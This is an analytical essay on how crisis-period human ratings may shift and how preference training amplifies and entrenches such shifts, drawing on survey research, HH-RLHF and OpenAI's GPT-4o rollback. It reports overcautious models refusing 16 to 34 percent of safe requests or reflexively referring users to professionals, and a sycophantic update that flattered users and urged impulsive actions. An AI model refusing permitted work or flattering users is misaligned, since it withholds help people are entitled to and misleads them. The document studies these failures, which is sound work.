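If a developer collects human ratings during a crisis, the raters may prefer different answers than they would at another time. Measuring the difference takes care, because people don't always give the same rating twice, even when nothing has happened.

### Ordinary variation

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much moral judgments vary within about two weeks. Participants read about pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 of these choices. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed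 at least three of the five sessions.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed three sessions judged each of them six times. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every fact favored the same patient.

Unsteady people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate small neural network on each participant's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted a lot than for people who were steady in both. When the researchers trained one language model, GPT-2, on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict a person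 who answers the same question differently one time in five.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a genuine change of mind but ignore noise, such as slips due to tiredness. Developers often can't tell the two apart from a person's choices alone. The steadiest participants relied more and more on a single fact as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the other facts, in which case the earlier answers are better.

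Repeating a question within a session can at least separate a shift from random slips. Suppose a person chooses patient A with probability p in one session and q in a later one. Averaged over the two sessions, two answers from the same session disagree with probability

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

and two answers from different sessions disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The rate of disagreement between sessions is therefore higher than the rate within them by (p − q)². If p and q are both 0.9, both rates are 18 percent. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the rates are 33 percent within sessions and 42 percent between them. The 9-point difference shows that the person's tendency has changed, but either reflection or fatigue could have caused the change.

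Random slips largely cancel out over many raters, but a crisis can push many people in the same direction. Suppose 500 of 1,000 raters prefer the more cautious of two answers. In an ordinary month, 100 raters switch to the cautious answer and 100 switch away from it, so the total stays at 500. In a crisis month, 150 switch to it and 50 switch away, so the total rises to 600. In both months 20 percent of the raters changed their answer, so counting individual changes would not reveal the crisis's effect. The effect appears in the average, which can shift because different people are answering, because they are answering less carefully, or because they want something different.

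### Who answers

Arechar and Rand (2021), in *Turking in the time of COVID*, examined 15,539 responses to 23 studies that their group ran from February to July 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After the US government announced social distancing on March 16, the share of new accounts in a typical study rose from 17 to 34 percent. The newcomers were more often non-white and Republican than established workers, which made the samples more like the country as a whole. The newcomers also did worse on reasoning puzzles and attention checks.

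An influx of this size can change the average rating even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of established raters and 60 percent of newcomers prefer the cautious answer. If newcomers grow from 17 to 34 percent of the pool, support for the cautious answer across the pool rises from 43.4 to 46.8 percent.

The pandemic explains only part of the differences Arechar and Rand found. Three weeks before the lockdown, they had stopped requiring workers to have a record of approved tasks. On one attention check, 23 percent of the workers recruited without that requirement failed, compared with 3 percent of those recruited with it. Workers who joined in the three weeks before the lockdown were close in age and gender to those who joined after it, but the later group gave more careless answers to the puzzles. In that group, 38 percent gave at least one answer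 that was neither correct nor the usual mistake, compared with 29 percent of the earlier group.

Arechar and Rand cite Moss and colleagues (2020), who looked at nearly all MTurk workers and found no demographic change. This is compatible with the change that Arechar and Rand measured, because most of that change came from new workers and Arechar and Rand's group had opened its studies to everyone. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* compared its participants before the pandemic, during lockdown and after reopening. It found no significant differences in age, gender, race or income, but its tests used only about 400 people and could have missed a moderate shift.

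Matching the demographics of an earlier sample may not make a crisis-period sample comparable to it. Aksoy, Chadd and colleagues, in *Behavioral Changes of MTurkers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that MTurk workers during the pandemic behaved differently from earlier ones in many economic tasks, even after accounting for demographic changes. Similar people may have changed their behavior, or the new workers may have differed in ways that age, gender and income don't capture. The pandemic workers behaved more like a representative sample of Americans from before the pandemic than like students. A developer comparing ratings from 2019 and 2020 could therefore attribute a difference to fear when it arose because the later raters were more typical of the population.

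### How carefully they answer

Between March and July 2020, Peyton, Huber and Coppock ran 33 replications of 12 earlier survey experiments, which they report in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). They recruited about 1,000 Americans a week through Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents. One experiment tests whether people choose a riskier response to a disease outbreak when the wording stresses losses instead of gains. Another tests whether people support spending on "aid to the poor" more than on "welfare."

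Ten of the 12 experiments gave the expected result again, one partly did, and one did not. People still took more risks when the wording stressed losses, even though they were living through a real outbreak. Peyton and colleagues conclude that the pandemic did not fundamentally threaten experiments of this kind.

The effects were smaller, though, averaging 73 percent of their pre-pandemic size when four estimates that pointed the wrong way are left out. Of the 65 remaining estimates, 41 come from a single experiment on attitudes to immigrants, in which the effects were 87 percent as large as before. In the other experiments they were 49 percent as large. Effects often shrink when researchers repeat an experiment, even without a pandemic. Peyton and colleagues cite a set of replications in economics, where the successful ones averaged about 66 percent of the original effect size, and a set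 in psychology that averaged about half. But other researchers had already repeated many of these 12 experiments and found larger effects, which makes ordinary shrinkage a less complete explanation.

Inattention probably explains some of it. If a treatment has no effect on people who don't read it, and 70 percent of a sample is paying attention, the measured effect will be 70 percent of the true one. Aronow and colleagues (2020) found that about 70 percent of Lucid respondents passed attention checks in those months. Adjusting for this would bring the average effect up to 104 percent of its earlier size. Peyton and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment is too large, because the earlier samples weren't fully attentive either.

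They could test the idea directly in an experiment on trust in government. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations among people who had passed an earlier attention check and 0.08 among those who had failed it. Only 19 percent passed, compared with 87 percent in the original study's 2017 sample. That sample came from MTurk, so the drop reflects a change of platform as well as year. In Arechar and Rand's comparison of platforms, 75 percent of Lucid workers failed a simple attention check.

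Respondents on Lucid were also becoming less attentive before COVID-19. People who reached a survey through an app, often a mobile game, were less likely to pass the attention checks, and their share of respondents rose from 13 percent in 2018 to 33 percent in 2019 and 41 percent in 2020. Researchers who compared 2018 with 2020 would blame the pandemic for a decline that began before it.

If careless raters choose at random, a reward model will still rank answers correctly but will understate how strongly attentive raters prefer one to another. Suppose 80 percent of attentive raters prefer one answer, and 30 percent of all raters choose at random. The preferred answer will win 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 percent of the comparisons. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted difference between the two answers' scores falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

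The replications provide much less evidence about whether people's preferences had changed. An experiment measures the difference between two groups who saw different wording, and anything that affects both groups equally doesn't change that difference. Suppose 40 percent of people choose the safe option under one wording and 60 percent under the other. If fear raises both figures by 15 points, to 55 and 75 percent, the difference is still 20 points and the replication succeeds. A reward model learns how often people chose the safe option, so the 15-point increase would change what it learns.

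### Willingness to take risks after 2008

To find out whether preferences themselves have changed, researchers have to ask the same people the same question before and during a crisis. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) reports the answers of 666 clients of a large Italian bank who were interviewed in the summer of 2007 and again in June 2009. When asked how much risk they would take with their investments, 16 percent chose "low return and no risk" in 2007, and 43 percent did in 2009.

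That answer could reflect pessimism about the stock market instead of a dislike of risk. The interviewers therefore also asked about a choice modeled on a television game, in which the client can open one of two doors, with 10,000 euros behind one and nothing behind the other, or take a certain sum instead. The gamble is worth 5,000 euros on average, and the risk premium is how much of that a client would give up to avoid the risk. The premium rose from 1,000 to 2,500 euros. The odds were the same both times, so gloomier views of the stock market can't have made the gamble look worse.

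Lost money doesn't explain most of the change. Clients who had lost nothing also became much more cautious, as did public employees and retired people on public pensions, whose incomes were fairly safe. Guiso and colleagues suspected fear, and tested this by showing some students five minutes of a violent horror film. Those students' risk premium was 27 percent higher than that of students who hadn't watched it, and the whole difference came from those who disliked horror films. The experiment shows that fear can produce a change of this kind with no money at stake, but not that fear changed the bank's clients.

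The study doesn't reliably identify which individuals changed. A client whose answer to the investment question became more cautious was only slightly more likely to demand a higher premium in the door game (the correlation between the two changes was 0.12). The kidney study gives reason to expect this, since single answers are noisy even when the average shift is large. The answers were still somewhat related to behavior, since clients whose answers became more risk-averse were four times as likely as others to sell their shares at the worst point of the crisis.

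Weber and colleagues (2013) reached a different result with customers of an online broker in England. Between September 2008 and March 2009 the customers put less of a hypothetical sum into shares, but their answers to questions about risk attitudes didn't change. They may have disliked risk no more than before and simply expected shares to do worse. Guiso and colleagues reply that the crisis had already begun by September 2008, so the English survey had no calm period for comparison. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the customers had already changed by then. A developer who starts checking raters' answers only after a crisis has become obvious would also lack a calm period for comparison.

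Neither study followed people into the recovery. A five-minute film can produce this fear, so it might also fade quickly once the news improves, but the survey ended in June 2009 and can't show whether it did.

### Rights and safety in the pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of values during the pandemic, used around 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries to examine how willing people were to give up rights for better public health. In every country, people with less income or education, or from disadvantaged racial groups, were less willing than others. A change in the mix of raters can therefore hide a change in values. If a crisis brings more disadvantaged people into a rater pool, measured support for restrictions could stay level even while each group's support rises.

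Fear for one's health made people much more willing to sacrifice rights. Alsan and colleagues estimated the effect using both experiments and naturally occurring differences in risk. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in health insecurity, roughly a typical person's distance from the average, raised this willingness by 68 to 83 percent of the gap between the average Chinese and the average American citizen.

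In an October 2020 version of the study, with 480,000 respondents, Alsan and colleagues (2020) found that people's willingness to give up rights changed as the pandemic went on, but its sensitivity to perceived health risk stayed fairly constant. People may have been applying the same rule to changing circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that willingness on a ten-point scale equals 3 plus half of the perceived risk. The same rule then gives a willingness of 7 when perceived risk is 8, and 4 when it is 2.

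If the rule holds after a crisis, people's answers should return to their old level when the danger passes, even if nobody reconsiders their values. A model trained on answers from the crisis would not make the same change unless its data included the level of risk. Without that information, it would learn that people answer 7, which was true only while they were afraid.

The surveys ran from March 2020 to January 2021, according to Alsan and colleagues, so they ended during the pandemic. They can show that support for restrictions moved with fear, but not where it settled afterward. One question was also about giving up rights "during a crisis like the current one," so someone could agree with it for the rest of their life and still oppose any restriction in ordinary times. A rater who chooses a cautious AI answer in a frightening month may have a similar condition in mind, but ratings rarely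 include one.

### Experiences that last for decades

Some effects of a crisis may outlast both the danger and the fear. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011), named for the generation that grew up in the Great Depression, tested whether people who had lived through bad markets avoided risk long afterwards. It used US household data from the Survey of Consumer Finances from 1960 to 2007.

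They summarized each person's experience as a weighted average of the returns in every year of that person's life so far:

A = Σ wₖ Rₖ, where wₖ = (age − k)^λ / Σ (age − k)^λ

Rₖ is the return k years ago, and both sums run from last year back to the year after birth. The term (age − k) is the person's age k years ago. The exponent λ determines the shape of the weights, and Malmendier and Nagel estimated it from the survey along with the effect of A. If λ is 0, every year of life counts equally. If it is positive, recent years count more, and if it is negative, childhood counts most.

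People who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own shares put a smaller part of their savings into them. People who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. Recent years had stronger effects than distant ones.

The formula makes a crisis fade slowly. Suppose shares return 8 percent in every year except three, when they lose 20 percent, and that a person was 27, 28 and 29 in those years. With λ set to 1 for simplicity, the person's experience changes with age like this:

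| Age | Weight of the three bad years | Experienced average return |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.3% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| 70 | 3.5% | 7.0% |

After 20 years, the bad years still have 36 percent of their initial weight. A discount factor of 0.9 a year would have cut it to 12 percent. After 40 years, the figures are 18 percent and 1.5 percent. Age during the crash also matters. Someone who was 57 to 59 at the time would have given it a weight of 9.8 percent at age 60, about half as much as the 30-year-old, because that person's weights are spread over more earlier years.

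In the Italian study, Guiso and colleagues measured a reaction that everyone shared. Malmendier and Nagel accounted for the survey year, which removes any such reaction, so *Depression Babies* measures the differences that remain between people with different histories. A crisis could therefore make everyone more cautious for a year or two and leave a smaller, longer effect that is strongest in those who were young at the time.

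The evidence for the longer effect comes from comparing people with different histories, so other differences between generations could explain some of the effect. The study accounted for age and household characteristics, but it could not randomly assign people to live through a depression. The study also concerns money, and the same weights may not apply to opinions about health advice or government restrictions.

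If they do apply, asking new raters a decade after a crisis won't fully restore the judgments of the years before it, and the answers would also depend on the raters' ages. With λ at 1, the year 2020 would have a weight in 2030 of 5.3 percent for a rater who was 10 in 2020, 4.2 percent for one who was 25 and 2.6 percent for one who was 55.

### Ratings for allocating hospital beds

A few researchers have tried to collect judgments about a crisis to guide an algorithm. In 2020, hospitals short of intensive-care beds had to decide which COVID-19 patients should get them. *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, by Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos, proposed a system that would ask committee members to compare pairs of policies and then recommend one that suited the whole group. The researchers tested it on two simulated committee members and collected no human ratings.

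*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023), a later study with real people, analyzed the answers of 193 MTurk workers who compared 25 possible policies for ranking patients by age and waiting time. The workers saw estimates of how many years of life each policy would save, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed for each of six age groups.

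The method assumes that people score a policy by weighting its results and adding them up. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. Suppose the only results are survival and equal access, with weights u and 1 − u. Policy A scores 0.8 on survival and 0.3 on access, and policy B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If a person prefers A, then 0.8u + 0.3(1 − u) ≥ 0.5u + 0.7(1 − u), so u is at least about 0.57. The algorithm picks each question so that the policy it finally recommends will score as high as possible under the least favorable weights that remain. It also allows for some inconsistent answers.

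Each worker answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random, then compared the policies recommended from each set of answers. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on the random questions, so choosing the questions well did help. The workers also disagreed considerably about the policies, and 128 of the 193 gave a sequence of answers to the algorithm's questions that nobody else gave.

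The study is useful as a test of the method, but a hospital would have reason to be careful with the ratings. The workers finished in six and a half minutes on average, or less than 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 figures apiece. Nearly four fifths were under 40, and the policies they were choosing between ranked patients by age. Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022) approached the separate question of whose preferences should count in *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, surveying people in 20 countries about five common triage rules.

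Johnston and colleagues asked the workers to imagine that they were hospital staff in May 2020, before vaccines were widely available. This specifies the circumstances a rater should consider, which most preference data leave unstated, but it can't reproduce the state of mind of someone who was there. If fear changes choices as much as the Italian study suggests, people imagining a crisis could answer differently from people living through one, and it wouldn't be obvious which group's answers to use.

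The results that the workers compared were also temporary, because Johnston and colleagues calculated them from British projections and survival rates for April to mid-July 2020. If treatment improved or fewer patients arrived, the same policy would produce different results, and a worker might prefer another policy even though their values hadn't changed. A hospital could still apply the estimated weights to new survival figures, but a record showing only that people preferred policy A to policy B would be much harder to update.

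## How preference training turns one period's ratings into lasting behavior

A comparison records which of two answers a rater preferred, but not why. When a developer trains an assistant on many such comparisons, a temporary preference can become stronger in the assistant than it ever was among the raters.

Suppose an assistant can answer a question about a sore throat either cautiously, by telling the user to see a doctor, or directly, by explaining how to treat it at home. In ordinary times 30 percent of raters prefer the cautious answer, and in a crisis 80 percent do. The developer collects half its ratings in each period and pools them, so the cautious answer wins 55 percent of the comparisons. When the crisis ends, the share of raters who prefer the cautious answer returns to 30 percent.

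### From comparisons to scores

If r_C and r_D are the reward model's scores for the cautious and the direct answer, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(C preferred to D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_C − r_D))

Equal scores give 50 percent. Read backwards, the formula gives the score difference that matches any share p of raters:

r_C − r_D = ln(p / (1 − p))

The pooled share of 55 percent gives a difference of 0.20, whereas the ordinary ratings alone would give −0.85 and the crisis ratings alone 1.39.

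Training finds the scores by minimizing a loss, which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write as

L = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Here xᵢ is the request, yᵢ⁺ is the answer the rater chose, yᵢ⁻ is the rejected answer, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the same two answers appear in many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that raters choose one of them equals the share of comparisons in which they did, here 55 percent. A reward model could learn both −0.85 and 1.39 only if something in the text indicated the period. A question that mentions an outbreak might indicate it, but a question about a sore throat probably wouldn't.

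Developers' choices about which ratings to keep can also change the share that comes from a crisis. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked raters to mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. If frightened people have stronger preferences, this rule would keep more of the crisis ratings than of the ordinary ones. For example, discarding 10 percent of the crisis ratings and 30 percent of the ordinary ones would raise the crisis share from 50 to 56 percent and the pooled preference for caution from 55 to 58 percent.

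### From scores to behavior

The developer then trains the assistant on these scores. If π(y) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, training tries to make this as large as possible:

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

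It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight β determines how much a given change costs.

Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1. Raising the cautious answer's share from 50 to 88 percent adds 0.077 to the average score and 0.033 to the penalty. Going to 100 percent would add only another 0.024 to the score but another 0.036 to the penalty, so the best stopping point is about 88 percent.

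The general solution is easiest to write in odds:

new odds of C = starting odds of C × e^((r_C − r_D) / β)

With a score difference of 0.20 and a β of 0.1, the exponential is about 7.4, so even starting odds become 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. Once raters have returned to their ordinary preferences, this assistant gives people the answer they prefer only 35 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for an assistant that always gives the direct answer.

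### What pooling does and what optimization does

Because the score difference is the logarithm of the raters' odds, the formula can also be written as

new odds of C = starting odds of C × (raters' odds of C)^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, training makes it give the cautious answer exactly as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a small majority becomes a near certainty.

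The table shows how often the assistant gives the cautious answer for different mixes of ratings:

| Crisis share of ratings | Pooled share preferring caution (same as β = 1) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 30% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

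In the main example, pooling raises the preference for caution from 30 to 55 percent, and optimization then raises it to 88 percent. Optimizing on ordinary ratings alone would have nearly eliminated the cautious answer. Pooling therefore determines which answer has the majority, and optimization exaggerates that majority.

At a β of 0.1, most of the change happens as the crisis share of the ratings rises from 30 to 50 percent, which raises the assistant's chance of giving the cautious answer from 12 to 88 percent. This sensitivity also speeds up recovery if the developer keeps collecting ratings and retraining. Starting from 50,000 ratings from each period, 25,000 new ordinary ratings would lower the chance of a cautious answer to 50 percent, and about 67,000 would lower it to 12 percent.

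The example's swing from 30 to 80 percent is larger than the one in the Italian bank survey, where the share of clients choosing the safest investment rose by 27 points. With half the ratings from each period, a 27-point swing would leave the assistant in the example cautious only 7 percent of the time. But on a question where 40 percent of raters ordinarily prefer caution, the same swing would raise the assistant's share of cautious answers from 2 to 80 percent. Questions on which raters are ordinarily close to evenly split are therefore most at risk.

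The result also depends on the starting model. If its pretraining text had already made it cautious 70 percent of the time, the same ratings would bring it to 95 percent.

These figures apply only if training reaches the exact optimum, which real training may not do. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.001, at which the formula would make the assistant cautious essentially every time. They thought so small a penalty had little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary. In such a case, how long the developer trains the model matters more than the penalty.

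The early models that Bai and colleagues trained show how far optimization can exaggerate a preference. Many recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness requests. We would expect similarly overcautious answers to ordinary questions in the example, although a crisis did not cause them here.

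### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on a rearrangement of the formula for the new odds, which expresses the score difference in terms of the assistant's own probabilities:

r_C − r_D = β × [ln(π(C) / π₀(C)) − ln(π(D) / π₀(D))]

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for one comparison:

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

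The developer can minimize this by adjusting the assistant directly. In the example, the minimum is again where the bracket times β equals 0.20, so even without a reward model, pooling leads the assistant to give the cautious answer the same 88 percent of the time.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, used DPO with a β of 0.1, as in the example. As is common, they first fine-tuned each model on the answers that raters had preferred, so the same ratings were used twice. If this fine-tuning moved the starting model in the example from 50 to 55 percent, DPO would then take it to 90 percent.

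### When and from whom Anthropic collected its ratings

Bai and colleagues' ratings became a widely used public dataset called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless." The researchers describe about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers asked the assistant for help and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the worse answer, so the other answer counts as the preferred one.

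Bai and colleagues began with experienced MTurk workers in the United States and found that about 20 people had supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. They then gave most of the important tasks to a group of about 30 workers from MTurk and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. With so few people, a change in the mood or circumstances of a handful could noticeably shift the ratings. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 percent of comparisons, so many of the choices were close or subjective.

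The harmlessness comparisons came from a larger project that collected data from 324 American workers between November 2021 and June 2022 (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Bai and colleagues published their paper in April 2022, so the comparisons they used probably date from the first half of that period. The helpfulness comparisons are harder to date, but Anthropic had released them by April 2022.

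The harmlessness ratings therefore come from the pandemic, including the Omicron winter, but not from the 2020 lockdowns. Without matching ratings from a calmer period, nobody can tell whether the timing affected them.

The pandemic does not seem to be a major subject of the conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the attempts to provoke harm into ten themes, such as theft, drugs, violence and privacy, and none was about the pandemic. They describe the helpful conversations as covering subjects such as cooking, history and holidays. Grouping by theme can miss a subject that comes up only occasionally, so some conversations may still mention COVID-19. Even if none do, the pandemic could still have affected the ratings, since a frightened rater might prefer caution on other subjects too.

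In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues did find a different temporary condition in the ratings, the poor quality of the answers available at the time. They read about 4,200 answers that workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 12 percent were good refusals or explanations. Another 44 percent were harmless only because the model had failed to respond sensibly, and the remaining 44 percent were harmful but better than the alternative. It was reasonable to choose a confused answer over an offensive one, but that did not mean people wanted confused answers.

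Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the full preference dataset, and the models refused between 16 and 34 percent of safe requests. Versions trained only on the helpfulness data refused about 0.1 percent. In one of the models, the word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of answers, up from 0.1 percent, often when the model claimed not to understand the question. The researchers think this is probably because the preferred answers in the data included many failed ones. Developers who reuse the data to train better models are training them on choices that raters made between worse answers.

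### Why old ratings stay in use

Each line of HH-RLHF contains only a chosen text and a rejected text, according to Anthropic's documentation, so a developer could not use dates to remove the ratings from a particular month. The published fields for Ganguli and colleagues' full conversations include an anonymous worker number but no date. Other datasets do include dates. For example, a public copy of the PRISM preference data, *prism alignment*, gives the time of each conversation, and all of them took place in November and December 2023.

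Public datasets also stay available long after collection ends. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that Anthropic hosts their dataset "but does not maintain" it, and that it will remain as it is. By 2024, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, more than 1,000 publications had cited the HH-RLHF paper and developers had used its data to train more than 200 models. Many researchers used the dataset mainly as a benchmark for training methods. Thinking Machines' *RLHF worked example* uses it to train a preference model, and Le and colleagues were still using it in 2026. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry on an Indian government data portal, offered it for training and evaluation in August 2026, although the page recorded only three downloads. These uses don't show how much the largest AI companies' current assistants depend on the dataset.

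Collecting new ratings may not refresh every part of a dataset. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for five weeks, mixing new comparisons with old ones. All 22,000 new comparisons were about helpfulness, so the models' standard for harmlessness still came entirely from earlier ratings. If a company collected its risk ratings during a crisis, updating only its helpfulness ratings could leave the ratings most affected by the crisis unchanged.

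Models can also pass on the preferences in old ratings by rating answers themselves. In Le and colleagues' experiments, a small reward model trained on human ratings labels new comparisons with the probability that one answer is better, and a larger model learns from those labels. In the sore throat example, that probability is 55 percent, so the larger model would learn the same score difference of 0.20, and the crisis preference would carry over without getting stronger.

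The preference for caution grows if the AI rater reports only which answer it prefers. The cautious answer has the higher score, so the AI rater would choose it every time. Adding 1,000 of these labels to 1,000 human ratings from the original pool would raise the preference for caution from 55 to 77.5 percent. That is close to the level among raters during the crisis, although the developer collected no new ratings from frightened people. The new labels would also have recent dates, so filtering out old ratings by date would not remove them.

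AI feedback doesn't always replace human ratings completely. Anthropic's method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, starts from models trained on human ratings of helpfulness.

Written instructions can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues told raters that the assistant should be especially humble on important or sensitive questions and encourage people to seek expert advice. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructs an AI judge to check whether an answer gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care." Neither rule was written for an emergency, and both may be sensible at any time.

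During an outbreak, a company could add a stricter rule, such as referring everyone who asks about a cough to a doctor. The rule would apply until someone changed it, even if raters' fear had faded, and an AI judge might apply it more consistently than people would. After the company removed the rule, the ratings made under it would remain in the training data. A written rule is easier to find and correct than a shift in raters' mood, because someone can read it and check whether the reason for it still exists. There seems to be no published case of an emergency rule outlasting its emergency in this way.

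### Why ordinary tests can miss the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If they choose these at random from the pool, the test set has the same share of crisis ratings as the training set. In the example, the reward model would predict that raters prefer the cautious answer. That prediction would be right 55 percent of the time on the test set, which is the best possible score there, but only 30 percent of the time on ratings collected after the crisis, which is worse than guessing.

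For a stricter check, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, trained an assistant to score well on one, and then scored it with the other. The two scores agreed at first but separated after about 150,000 training samples, as the assistant began to exploit mistakes specific to the reward model it was trained on. They warned that the two reward models might also share mistakes. A temporary preference present in both halves would be a shared mistake, so the check could not detect it.

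Le and colleagues tested reward models on datasets not used in training. They used three collections of helpfulness ratings and three of harmlessness ratings, with HH-RLHF in both groups. They trained larger models on a smaller model's labels and measured how much more accurate the larger models became than the smaller one.

Improvements on the training dataset often shrank or disappeared on other datasets. In one test, a model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset. In a second test, a training method that did well on the dataset it was used with produced a model slightly less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

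Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing large changes to the model's internal representations of the answers. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one model was still 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The datasets differed in their requests, answer styles and instructions to raters, so these results are only indirect evidence about ratings from different periods. The remedy, keeping the model's representations close to the original, also probably wouldn't solve the crisis problem. It can help a model that has learned features specific to one dataset, but in the sore throat example people give opposite ratings to identical answers, and the remedy gives the model no information about which ratings are out of date.

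### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

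OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 above. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the agreeable answer's combined score is 0.14 lower. If β is 0.1 and the model initially gives each answer half the time, after training it gives the agreeable one 20 percent of the time. If the two signals are weighted equally instead, the agreeable answer scores 0.10 higher, and the model gives it 73 percent of the time. The behavior reverses even though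 the users' opinions and the main signal stay the same.

Before release, small trials had suggested that users liked the new model, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well in the trials. Those trials relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. Trials during a crisis could have the same weakness, since frightened users might approve of a model trained on frightened people's ratings.

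In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In this documented case, OpenAI linked a change in its feedback signals to an unwanted change in behavior. Nothing suggests that users were living through unusual conditions, so this was not a case of crisis ratings. The update also included work on memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the evidence doesn't establish how much the user feedback contributed.

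The problem was also easier to catch than entrenchment would be. The model's behavior changed within two days, and OpenAI still had the previous version to compare it with and return to. A model trained on crisis ratings might suit people well at release and become wrong only gradually as conditions improved, so the problem would not begin with any particular update.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare reward models trained on ratings from a crisis with ones trained on ratings from ordinary times. Surveys show that people's judgments can change in a crisis, but it is an inference that their ratings of AI answers change too. The training formulas show what would happen if they did.

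To test whether a crisis changes people's preferences, researchers would need a fixed group of people to regularly rate the same two answers to each of a fixed set of requests. The ratings would have to begin before the crisis and continue after it. Using the same answers throughout would prevent improvements in AI models from looking like changes in people's preferences.

The researchers could then train one reward model on ordinary ratings, one on the same number of crisis ratings and one on an equal mixture of the two. Comparing two reward models trained on ratings from different ordinary months would show how much the results vary without a crisis. To detect a change from 50 to 55 percent in the average preference, the study would need about 1,600 independent comparisons from each period. It would need more comparisons if a few people supplied most of them, because one person's ratings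 tend to be similar.

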